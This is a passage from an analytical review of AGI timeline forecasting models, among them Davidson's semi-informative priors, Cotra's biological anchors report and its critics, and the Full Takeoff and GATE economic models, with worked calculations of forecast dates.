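### Objections

Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, so that year was not a "first trial" with a 1 in 300 chance of success. Inventions tend to be infeasible until certain prerequisites exist and then become much easier, which is hard to reconcile with a constant p. Epoch AI concedes that the assumption is dubious but notes that Davidson relaxed it in an extension of the model.

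In the extension, AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own prior. Davidson kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25% and changed only the number of achievements. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring more achievements makes AGI very unlikely in the early years, so more of the 25% falls in later years.

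This reply works only for someone who has no idea how many achievements are still missing. Open Philanthropy's report also covers the case where the forecaster does know. If researchers have pursued each one since 1956, even Laplace's generous rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036. For three of them the chance is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

So a belief that AGI needs three more breakthroughs can outweigh everything else in the model. But the independence assumption is so strong that someone who had seen researchers complete 997 of 1,000 steps would be no more optimistic about the last three. In practice, one breakthrough often makes the next easier, and the same surge of talent can speed up the search for all of them.

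Choosing the reference classes is a matter of judgement, as Davidson mostly concedes. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* lists others that reviewers suggested, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, hard business problems, and the time between the first idea for a technology and a working version. Davidson argues that a few imperfect comparisons are better than none. Epoch AI agrees that the choice greatly affects the result.

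These comparisons are also too loose to distinguish between similar milestones. A historian of technology would probably choose the same f for AI that can do every task as for AI that can do every occupation, but the AI researchers surveyed gave very different dates for the two.

The most damaging objection today is that the method cannot account for visible progress. Its only evidence about results is that AGI has not arrived, so a year that produces an impressive new system still counts as a failure if the system falls short of AGI. When Davidson assumed that the state of research ruled out AGI before the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. He also acknowledged that his model does not treat rapid growth in the number of researchers as a sign of progress, even though people join a field that is doing well.

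Davidson treats the prior as only a starting point, to be adjusted for evidence about AI itself. He says it stops being useful when people can measure how much progress they have made and how fast they are making it, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. They should then extend that trend instead. AI now has several such measures, although nobody knows what score would amount to AGI.

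### Using the prior in 2026

If we count 2026 as another year without AGI, the calendar version gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036. The yearly chance has hardly changed since 2020 despite visible progress in AI, so the 2.6% figure is not suitable as a forecast.

The method makes more sense for a single missing ingredient, because benchmarks measure what existing systems can do and are little help in predicting when someone will find a new technique. Suppose AGI needs a way for AI to keep learning on the job, researchers have looked for one for ten years, and f was 1/20. The chance of finding it within five years is then 5 ÷ (20 + 10 + 4), or 15%. If more money and talent tripled the number of trials per year from now on, the chance would be 15 ÷ (20 + 10 + 14), or 34%. These inputs are invented, but a forecaster who expects a new paradigm has to assume something similar, and the formula makes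 those assumptions explicit.

It can also show how much depends on continued investment. By 80,000 Hours' figures, training computation has grown about 4.2-fold a year, and would grow only about 1.7-fold if spending stayed flat. If the faster rate has held since 2020, Davidson's computation trials and an f of 1/300 give these chances of AGI between 2027 and 2036:

spending keeps growing: 68 ÷ (300 + 234 + 67) ≈ 11%

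spending stays flat: 25 ÷ (300 + 234 + 24) ≈ 4.5%

Both percentages depend heavily on f, but continued growth in spending makes AGI by 2036 about two and a half times as likely for any f between 1/1,000 and 1/100.

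## Estimating the computing power AGI needs: the 2020 Biological Anchors report

Davidson's prior requires no estimate of what it would take to build AGI, but his colleague Ajeya Cotra had started from one a year earlier. In her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimated how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently powerful model, then worked out when a company could afford it. Her median date was about 2050.

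Cotra's milestone is transformative AI, which she pictured as a single model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She defined it by its effects rather than its abilities, but people who debated the report mostly treated it as equivalent to AGI.

Researchers had been comparing computers with brains for decades before Cotra's report. In 1988 Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer needs about ten trillion operations per second, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended similar hardware trends and predicted human-level AI by 2029. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted it for about 2028. They started from the computation a brain performs while running, whereas Cotra focused on the much larger amount of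 computation needed for training.

### Six guesses about the requirement

Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence. But "training" a brain could mean one person's childhood or the whole of evolution, so she considered six hypotheses. These are her medians, in arithmetic operations using the methods of 2020, as Epoch AI lists them in an illustrated guide to the report:

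| Anchor | What it is based on | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
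| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

The three horizon anchors have most of the weight. In each, Cotra assumed that the model performs about as many operations as a brain in one "subjective second", the time it needs to process what a person takes in during a second (three or four words, for a reader). She gave it the number of parameters, or adjustable values, that is typical for a network of that power. Experiments with existing networks then suggested how many data points it would need to learn from. The total is:

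training computation = operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

The middle term is the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets this feedback almost immediately. One that learns to plan a long project might not get it until the project is finished, so each data point requires more computation. Cotra considered this the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

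The two extreme anchors are less credible estimates. Under the lifetime anchor, an AI on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for playing *StarCraft II*, would have had a substantial chance of being transformative. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed on average as much as a nematode worm.

### When a company could afford it

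Cotra combined three trends. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit that also varied by anchor.

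The medium-horizon anchor shows how these assumptions produce a date. Cotra's starting assumption was that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025, and a 30% yearly gain from better methods is near the middle of her range. The calculation ignores her limits on the total gain from better methods.

affordable in 2025: 10^9 dollars × 4 × 10^17 = 4 × 10^26 operations

value in 2020 methods: 4 × 10^26 × 1.3^5 ≈ 1.5 × 10^27

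shortfall: 3 × 10^34 ÷ 1.5 × 10^27 = 2 × 10^7

yearly growth: 1.41 (spending) × 1.32 (prices) × 1.3 (methods) ≈ 2.4

log(2 × 10^7) ÷ log 2.4 ≈ 19 years, or 2044

Spending reaches its ceiling of roughly $440 billion a little before then and afterwards grows only as fast as GDP, which delays the crossing to about 2045. The same calculation gives 2038 for the short horizon and 2055 for the long one.

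Cotra used a wide range of values around each median. Combining them gave an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reaches 50% in 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that these results were close to her overall view at the time, including a probability of about 15% by 2036.

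The report's estimate of the computing power required spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that such a wide range should hardly reduce anyone's uncertainty. But exponential growth makes the range of dates much narrower. At 2.4-fold growth a year, a tenfold error in the requirement changes the date by only 2.6 years, so 20 orders of magnitude take about half a century to cross. The conclusion that transformative AI would probably come this century could therefore hold even if the guesses about brains were very bad, but it required a much more accurate estimate of the growth rate.

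### Spending as a fixed curve

Cotra's spending curve is exogenous. She justified it with facts about company finances, which Hadshar quotes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The biggest technology companies each had tens of billions of dollars in cash, and Cotra guessed that one could borrow another $100–500 billion for a project as valuable as transformative AI. Since a whole project might cost two to ten times as much as its final training run, she concluded that spending $100 billion on the final run was plausible by 2040. She looked at two past projects to set a ceiling on spending: the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP spread over five years, and the Apollo program, which cost 3.6% over its four peak years.

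Some of this reasoning assumes an investment loop. Cotra expected that if progress continued, AI companies would make up more of the economy and so be able to borrow more. But as in Davidson's prior, the loop influenced only the choice of figures. Davidson's 2023 model keeps Cotra's anchors but makes investment respond to progress.

Hadshar used forecasts from a 2022 tournament to test how much the model's inputs matter. The median superforecaster's answers implied that spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years instead of every two, and that computing prices would halve every 4.1 years. Putting these figures into Cotra's model, along with somewhat faster algorithmic progress, moved its median forecast from 2050 to about 2090. Spending growth made the most difference. The superforecasters expected the largest run to cost only $35 million in 2024, and Hadshar noted that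 this was already too low in 2023.

Faster spending growth has a limited effect on the forecast. Epoch AI found that the cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, whereas Cotra assumed 1.4-fold growth after 2025. Replacing 1.4 with 2.4 in the hand calculation still gives a medium-horizon date of 2045. Spending reaches its ceiling of 1% of GDP around 2032 instead of 2043, and further progress then depends on cheaper chips and better methods. In this model, a boom can bring transformative AI forward only until spending reaches that ceiling, while a funding collapse could delay it by decades.

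Cotra's starting level of spending was probably too high. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record cost of a training run using Epoch AI's data, and in July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. This counts only the share of the hardware's cost that the run uses up, so it is lower than the price of the data center. Cotra also underestimated how many operations a dollar would buy. By 2022 she had raised her estimate for 2025 almost tenfold, because newer chips were two to three times better, large companies paid two to three times less than she had assumed, and developers used their chips more efficiently. The two errors affect the total in opposite directions, so the 4 × 10^26 operations in the calculation may still be a reasonable figure for 2025.

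### Better methods as a smooth gain

Cotra distinguished the steady improvement of existing methods from breakthroughs that make an impossible training task feasible. She represented steady progress with a halving time for the computing power that training requires. Her spreadsheet can account for breakthroughs by changing, over time, the 10% probability that no anchor is high enough. Otherwise, it includes new methods only as a smooth yearly gain.

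Cotra's main evidence was the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, and such a model might need separate advances in language, vision and movement. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model, and that many readers would want to change it.

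### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI and founder of the forum LessWrong, attacked the whole approach in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. The essay is largely a dialogue with an imagined representative of Open Philanthropy.

Yudkowsky mainly argued that different methods use computation so differently that the amount one needs doesn't indicate how much another needs. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. He thought comparing AI research with evolution was equally uninformative, because researchers can understand a problem and design a solution, while evolution can't. A paradigm shift might reduce the requirement by any amount, and the first AGI might not have the properties that Cotra's parameters describe. Extrapolating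 the efficiency of present methods would then give a precise estimate of something other than the computation AGI needs.

He also argued that if AGI arrives in 2040, its makers will probably have used a route nobody knows today, so the estimate won't apply. If it arrives in 2025 by a known route, he said, the estimate was far too high. Either way, he expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, because researchers would keep looking for methods that need less computing power than her brute-force approach.

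The imagined representative replies that the model already includes algorithmic progress. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary of the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander relayed this reply and the claim that changing the term for algorithmic progress makes little difference to the result. The corrected dates from the hand calculation, given below, suggest otherwise.

### Karnofsky's reply, and what survives

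Within weeks, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy objected in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of the essay attacks assumptions the report does not make. Cotra had devoted a section to the possibility that transformative AI would come by a different path. She argued that once developers can afford to train an enormous model by known methods, somebody will probably do so or will already have found a cheaper way. The calculation is therefore a soft upper limit on the date, and a paradigm shift would only make AI arrive earlier.

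Karnofsky is right about what the report contains. Cotra wrote that her model probably overstates the chance of transformative AI in the near term, when data or regulation might hold developers back, and understates it in the long term, when they would probably have found another way to build it.

This defense treats the result as an upper limit, but Cotra recommended reading it as a rough central estimate because she judged that the reasons to expect an earlier date and the reasons to expect a later one roughly cancelled out. Yudkowsky's objection still applies here. The calculation gives a date for one route that needs a lot of computing power, and Cotra used her judgement to decide how far the possibility of routes that need less should move that date.

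Yudkowsky also questioned the upper limit. He suspected that scaling up the exact GPT design with then-current training techniques would stop producing gains at about the level expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky considered something close to that design a strong contender, given decades of further innovation. Later models have gone far beyond GPT-4 while still using transformers, which favors Karnofsky. But they rely heavily on newer training for step-by-step reasoning, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's exact prediction.

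His appeal to Platt's Law, a half-joking rule that AI forecasters always put AGI thirty years away, was a weaker argument, because a forecast can fit that pattern and still be roughly right. Karnofsky's own median was forty years away, and he knew people who had read the same report and expected AGI in fifteen years or less. He also thought that Moravec's forecast, which he took to mean 2010–2020, looked impressive for one made in 1988.

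### What went wrong

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. At her original growth rates, the tenfold correction to operations per dollar can explain only two or three of those ten years. By February 2026 even 2040 seemed too late to many forecasters, and Alexander published a retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, examining why a model with sensible assumptions had missed by so much.

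Alexander relied on John Crox, who had compared the inputs to Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's data. The models had effective compute growing about 3.6-fold a year, but the actual figure was 10.7. (The 3.6 is higher than the 2.4 that Cotra's settings give for the years after 2025, perhaps because she expected spending to grow much faster before then.) Alexander attributed the gap mainly to algorithmic progress, which Cotra had assumed would add about 30% a year. Epoch AI's figure was 200%, or a tripling each year. Over a decade, Cotra's rate multiplies the value of a given amount of computation by 14, and Epoch AI's multiplies it by 59,000.

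When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the date came out at 2030. Davidson's version includes a research automation loop, so this doesn't show what the correction would do to Cotra's own forecast. The hand calculation isolates the effect. These dates are for the medium-horizon anchor, with each gain from methods applied from 2020 onward and Cotra's prices and spending unchanged:

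| Yearly gain from better methods | Where the figure comes from | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Near the middle of Cotra's range | 2045 |
| 1.7-fold | Her main source, without her adjustment | 2039 |
| 2.5-fold | An Epoch AI estimate from December 2022 | 2034 |
| 3-fold | Crox's comparison | 2032 |

Raising total growth after 2025 to 10.7-fold, which also corrects spending and prices, moves the last date to 2030. Methods alone therefore account for thirteen of the fifteen years. Cotra assumed slower progress than her source had measured, which accounts for about six of those thirteen years. Her limits on the total gain would make the shifts in the later rows smaller, because threefold progress would reach any fixed limit much sooner.

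Alexander counted this as a partial success for the method, since correcting one input brings the date close to what many forecasters now believe. That test is generous, because current opinion could also be wrong and nobody has yet confirmed that 3 × 10^34 operations is the right requirement.

### A missed shift or faster steady progress

Alexander thought the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected had not happened. He saw only two sharp changes in trend: one in the size of training runs around 2010, before the report, and one in time horizons around 2024, when reasoning models appeared. He considered the second too small to explain the error. He still thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect AGI before 2050, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would find a replacement.

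A rejoinder published the same month argued that reasoning models were exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. According to the rejoinder, GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations of GPT had each used about a hundred times as much as their predecessor, so much of the improvement must have come from something other than larger training runs. A commenter replied that the new technique had produced about two years of progress cheaply but would soon become expensive to extend.

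Reasoning models seem to have sped up progress, but they came too late to be the main explanation for Cotra's error. In December 2022, almost two years before the first reasoning model, Epoch AI published an estimate that computing requirements were halving every nine months. That estimate alone accounts for 11 of the 15 years in the table. Cotra's rate was already much too slow for the methods that existed when she wrote the report. More recent estimates of algorithmic progress are even higher, and some of that steady gain may consist of small paradigm shifts.

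The rejoinder's other criticism is more damaging. Alexander had defended the strange anchors by pointing out that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, so removing them hardly changes the forecast. But a sensible average is no evidence that the process behind it was sound. The author argued that if a method assigns real weight to a calculation about nematodes, readers should also be suspicious of its less peculiar estimates.

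David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the retrospective, pointed out that Cotra had started counting algorithmic progress from an arbitrary year, 2020. Alexander passed this on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the AI of 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than a brain, give or take a factor of ten, based partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and of solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020, although Yudkowsky had complained that Cotra tied her estimate too closely to present methods. They would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. Starting in 2000, at the same 30% a year, would have moved the medium-horizon date from 2045 to 2038.

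The estimated compute requirement may well be wrong by a large factor. At the corrected growth rates, effective compute reaches about 10^31 operations in 2027, when the AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace the best human researchers. If such AI arrives then and proves transformative, the medium-horizon anchor was about 3,000 times too high. But because effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, that error delays the forecast date by only a little over three years, compared with the thirteen years added by the slow rate of algorithmic progress the report assumed.

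Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had identified a related flaw by 2022. Cotra gave the computing requirement a distribution covering many orders of magnitude but used single values for the trends in prices and algorithms, which made the forecast overconfident. If she had allowed for a real chance that algorithms were improving threefold a year, the model would have given more than an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030.

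## Economic models in which investment responds to progress

Cotra's spending curve was set outside her model, but two later models let investment respond to progress. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, presented in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), keeps her idea of a computing requirement but adds an economy in which AI gradually takes over work, including AI research. *GATE*, a 2025 Epoch AI paper by Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, calculates how much a society that plans ahead would choose to invest.

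### From 20% to 100% of tasks

Davidson's milestone is AI that could "readily automate" essentially all cognitive tasks, whether or not organizations actually use it to do so. "Readily automate" means that organizations could profitably put AI to work on those tasks within a year, and that there are enough chips to replace everyone who does them now.

His main question was how long it would take to reach AGI from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. AI at that earlier level could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output. His best estimate was that, with 2020 methods, training it would take 10^32 operations and training AGI would take 10^36. He thought the gap could be from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might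 be enough to close the gap. Data on brain size and IQ suggested a gap of only about a hundredfold.

With his best guesses, growing human investment alone would cross the gap in about 12 years. Letting AI help with research and production cuts this to five. If AI automates a share x of tasks and people move to the remaining ones, output grows by a factor between these two values:

1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)³

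Automating half of all tasks therefore raises output between twofold and eightfold. Output doubles if AI only matches the human output on each task it takes over, and rises eightfold if the supply of AI labor is unlimited. The gain is limited even then because people still have to do the other half of the tasks, a bottleneck that economists call a Baumol effect. Davidson applied the same reasoning to AI research, so in his model AI that can do half the work at least doubles the research effort.

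For a given amount of computation required for AGI, the less computation 20% automation takes, the sooner AGI arrives, because weaker systems start to help with research earlier.

### Diminishing returns to research

Both models turn research effort into progress with a type of equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In GATE's version for software:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

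S is software efficiency, the algorithmic gain since the starting year. I is yearly spending on software research, and θ is a constant that makes the equation fit the observed rate of progress. The exponent λ determines how much extra spending speeds up progress, and φ determines how much harder progress becomes as S rises. An equation of the same form describes hardware efficiency, the number of operations a dollar's worth of chips can perform per year.

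GATE's documented defaults for software are λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.32. Doubling the research budget makes progress only 10% faster (2^0.14 ≈ 1.10), while each doubling of S makes it 20% slower (2^−0.32 ≈ 0.80). A constant budget therefore yields slower and slower progress. In the long run:

growth rate of S = (λ ÷ φ) × growth rate of research input

Davidson estimated this ratio at 1.25 for software and about 5 for hardware. If software research grows 25% a year, for example, software efficiency grows 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years. GATE uses the same 1.25 for research labor but assumes that extra money buys extra labor inefficiently, which lowers the ratio for spending to 0.44.

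The ratio also indicates whether the research automation loop can run away without more chips. If AI does all the research, the research input grows in proportion to S, so the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ − φ). Progress then accelerates if the ratio is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Davidson thought runaway software progress was more likely than not once AGI exists. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. The forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that allowing for this cuts one estimate of the ratio about threefold, to below 1.

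GATE has no separate term for AI researchers, so AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, which leaves more money to spend on research. Potlogea and Ho (2025), two of the model's creators, acknowledge in *AI and explosive growth redux* that this effectively excludes a software explosion, because the whole economy would have to grow by about 1,000% a year to pay for one.

### When investors wake up

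Davidson expected investors to underrate AI until its economic potential became obvious, and then to "wake up". In his model this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. Growth in hardware research then rises from about 4% to 17% a year, and growth in software research from 20% to 25%. World spending on AI computation doubles every three years. The share spent on the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a limit, and the cost of that run can rise to about 1% of world GDP.

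Davidson's model calculates only part of the investment loop. Spending rises automatically with GDP, and progress in AI triggers a jump in spending, but Davidson chose the size of that jump himself. He looked at precedents such as wartime munitions production and American defense research after the Second World War. He admitted that he had not modeled the incentives to invest and called his spending assumptions "hacky".

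Real investors seem to have increased spending earlier than Davidson's model assumes. Davidson estimates that automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to GDP, so reaching the model's 6% threshold would add about $3 trillion. Frontier AI now earns only about $100 billion a year, and spending on training was growing rapidly long before revenue reached that level. The comparison is rough because AI can probably do more than customers currently pay for. Still, Davidson's trigger depends only on what AI can already do and leaves out the expectations that drive real spending.

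### GATE's far-sighted planner

Expectations are central to GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. An imaginary planner divides each year's world output among consumption, AI chips, hardware research, software research and other capital such as buildings and machines. The planner also decides how much computing power to use for training AI and how much for running it. The aim is to maximize the total, over all future years t, of:

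e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person and n is population growth, 0.25% a year. The discount rate β, 5% a year, makes later consumption count for less. The exponent η, 1.45, sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If consumption per person doubles, another dollar of it is worth 37% as much (2^−1.45 ≈ 0.37).

In the model, AI has automated 10% of tasks at the start and automates all of them once effective compute reaches 10^36.5 operations. Between a lower threshold and that point, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. The planner knows this curve from the beginning. Because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, it is worth sacrificing a great deal to reach full automation sooner, so the planner starts investing long before AI generates much revenue.

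With default settings, the optimal investment in AI for 2025 in the GATE model was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Erdil and colleagues put actual spending by the major AI firms in 2024 at about $200 billion, so the model's optimum was about 125 times as high. Epoch AI called a similar result unrealistic in its announcement of the model, *GATE: Modeling the trajectory of AI and automation* (2025), and advised readers not to treat the model's outputs as precise predictions.

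The planner invests this much even though GATE makes haste expensive. Chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialized suppliers, so the cost per chip rises with the speed of expansion:

cost ÷ normal price = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) ÷ (χax)

In this formula for adjustment costs, x is the computing power added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. By default, a is two years and χ is 4. Expanding the stock by half within a year costs 3.75 times the normal price, and doubling it costs ten times the normal price. With GATE's starting values, raising chip spending a hundredfold from $200 billion buys only about four times as many new chips. But because the price depends on additions relative to the stock, a bigger stock makes the next expansion cheaper, which is another reason to start investing early.

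An optional setting makes the planner less certain by adding possible curves on which automation stalls before reaching 100%. The planner discards each curve once AI passes its stalling point. Potlogea and Ho tried a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, combined with a second option in which investors receive only a tenth of the benefit of research because competitors and the public get the rest. Together these cut AI investment in 2025 from 24% of world output to about 15%. The second option alone hardly changed investment.

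Uncertainty also produces a version of Davidson's wake-up in GATE. When automation passes 30% in that example, the planner's confidence in full automation jumps from 50% to 100%, which makes the case for investing much stronger. This jump follows from the planner's beliefs, so modelers don't have to choose its size.

### What an extra dollar does

In Davidson's model, an extra dollar of AI revenue affects spending on the largest training run only by adding to world output. The run gets at most 1% of that output, so at most a cent of the dollar would reach it. An extra dollar that investors put directly into the run would raise its budget by the full dollar.

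A single dollar is too small to affect the date noticeably, so suppose that investors permanently double spending on the largest run. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, effective compute grows ten-thousandfold in five years, or about 6.3-fold a year. The doubling brings every later milestone forward by:

log 2 ÷ log 6.3 ≈ 0.38 years, or four and a half months

The full effect is somewhat larger, because AI also starts helping with research earlier.

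Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, thought it traced the flow of money from automation into new chip factories better than earlier models did. In GATE, on average, about 24 cents of each dollar of output in 2025 goes to AI. Some of this buys chips, which allow larger training runs, and the rest pays for software and hardware research. Better software improves every existing chip, while better hardware improves only new ones.

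Adjustment costs make the effect on the date smaller at first. Doubling chip spending from $200 billion buys only 26% more new chips. GATE allows AI to make up for a training run about 300 times too small by using more computation on each task, so a run of about 10^34 effective operations is enough for full automation. The largest run at the start of 2025 was about 5 × 10^25. Reaching 10^34 by 2034, the date that GATE's median settings give, takes growth of about 8.4-fold a year:

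log 1.26 ÷ log 8.4 ≈ 0.11 years, or six weeks

If the extra spending continues, the growing stock of chips lowers the cost of expansion and the gain approaches four months.

### The dates

These are the main results from the two models:

| Model and settings | Full automation possible |
|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's best guesses | 2044 |
| Full Takeoff Model, median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 2043 |
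| The same, with a median AGI requirement of about 10^31 operations | 2033 |
| Full Takeoff Model, original settings, as the AI Futures Project reports them | 2040 |
| Full Takeoff Model, updated with later data | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| GATE, median settings | 2034 |

The last three dates come from the AI Futures Project's comparison of forecasting methods. The comparison's 2040 date is earlier than the dates in Davidson's report, probably because he later allowed extra computation at run time to make up for a smaller training run. He estimated that this change brings AGI about five years closer.

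For the same requirement, Cotra's framework gives 2050 and Davidson's gives 2044. Davidson estimated that automation moved the date about six years earlier and faster growth in spending moved it two years earlier, while other changes moved it later. The research loop thus mattered about three times as much as the extra investment. The updated dates are earlier still because, as Crox found, effective compute has grown much faster than the model assumed.

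GATE's date of 2034, which looks close to many current forecasts, depends on an investment boom that did not happen. With realistic spending, the date would be later. But GATE's threshold may well be too high, which would make the date too late. GATE takes the threshold from Cotra, who measured her requirement in the methods of 2020, but it counts software progress only from 2025. If methods improved threefold a year in between, the same requirement would be 243 times lower in GATE's units. The two errors would partly cancel, so the date could be about right.

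### Where a new method fits

Davidson stated plainly that AGI in his framework comes from improving and scaling up current methods, without any new paradigm. A new method can enter the model only by reducing the computation AGI needs or by increasing software efficiency. His comparison with Cotra's framework indicates what a lower requirement is worth:

| Operations needed with 2020 methods | Date in Cotra's framework | Date in the Full Takeoff Model |
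|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 2062 | 2050 |

A method that trains AGI with a thousand times less compute would bring AGI forward by six years from either of the higher requirements. In Cotra's framework, it would save seven years in one case and twelve in the other. The feedback loops make the date less sensitive to the requirement, because a higher requirement gives automation more time to speed up progress. Davidson also assumed a wider gap for higher requirements. These figures apply if the method is available from the start. Discovering it halfway through would save less time.

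A new paradigm might also raise GATE's upper limit on software efficiency, which is based on the "current paradigm of deep learning", but the user would have to decide when and by how much. The paper gives this limit as 10,000 times the 2025 level in one place and 100,000 times in another. Efficiency grows more slowly as it approaches the limit. With the lower limit, its growth rate has already halved by the time software is 100 times as efficient as in 2025.

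Neither model can represent a method that makes new abilities possible without making existing ones more efficient. Erdil and colleagues concede that a new design might do this, which could make full automation arrive earlier or later than it does in GATE. They did not try to model such breakthroughs separately because nobody understands well enough how they relate to efficiency gains.

In both models, more research spending speeds up a smooth trend but doesn't raise the chance of finding a missing idea. GATE's planner can believe that AI might stall at 30% of tasks, but Erdil and colleagues always set the true curve to reach 100%. GATE can therefore represent a missing paradigm only as a mistaken belief held by the planner.

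Davidson dealt with this partly by judgement. He listed the need for new paradigms as one reason progress might be slower than his model implies. He put the chance of a large, sudden jump in AI progress around the human level at about 6%. He also added about ten percentage points to the chance of going from 20% to 100% automation in under a year, mainly because of such jumps.

### Objections and replies

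GATE's planner is much more rational and better informed than real investors. Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, called the planner a reasonable starting point but wanted to see how taxes, subsidies and other distortions would change the results. He noted that companies ignore the benefits and dangers their research creates for others. They might overinvest if they expect the winner to take most of the market.

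Potlogea and Ho reply that even after they tried to make the model's investors more realistic, the optimal investment in the model was still far higher than actual investment. They suggest other explanations, including fear of regulation or taxes and the unknown cost of automating physical work, but say they cannot identify the main one. They still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. This evidence is weak, because when a model's investors spend about a hundred times as much as real ones, the most likely explanation is that the model describes investors badly.

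The relationship between computation and automation is even less certain. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, the economists Benzell and Fradkin complained that Erdil and colleagues had not justified the shape of the curve relating the two. They also questioned whether automating a task always matters much. For example, software already writes most of the podcast's transcripts, but without it the podcast would probably not have any. Benzell said he had no idea where the starting figure of 10% automation came from, but the paper cites the historical share of world output spent on computing and a study of American jobs between 1987 and 2017. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that they have only weak evidence for the curve, and they let users change where it begins and ends.

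Davidson's curve has the same problem. He could vary its endpoints in thousands of simulations, but this does not test whether computation determines how many tasks AI can do. If the last few tasks need something besides computation, such as data from years of work in the physical world, both models give dates that are too early.

Critics of the models' economics mostly argue that the models understate bottlenecks. GATE's default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Benzell and Fradkin gave about a one-in-a-thousand chance. Potlogea and Ho, who also think it extremely unlikely, responded by simulating a less favorable case, with uncertain investors, underfunded research and workers who cannot change jobs after AI takes over their tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks. This suggests that the acceleration doesn't depend on any one of the assumptions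 they changed, but all the simulations still assume that AI can perfectly substitute for people, even in physical work, without requiring robots. Golub also doubted that a single constant could describe how well AI and human work complement each other, since AI might assist experienced workers at first and replace them later.

The time needed to move data between chips may also be a bottleneck. Erdil and colleagues cite research showing that it could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Even if software became 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025, a run equivalent to 10^34 operations at 2025 efficiency would need 10^30 physical operations, which is within that range. Buying more chips would not remove this limit, so GATE's planner could spend the necessary amount and still miss the date.

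## Extending the trend in benchmark scores

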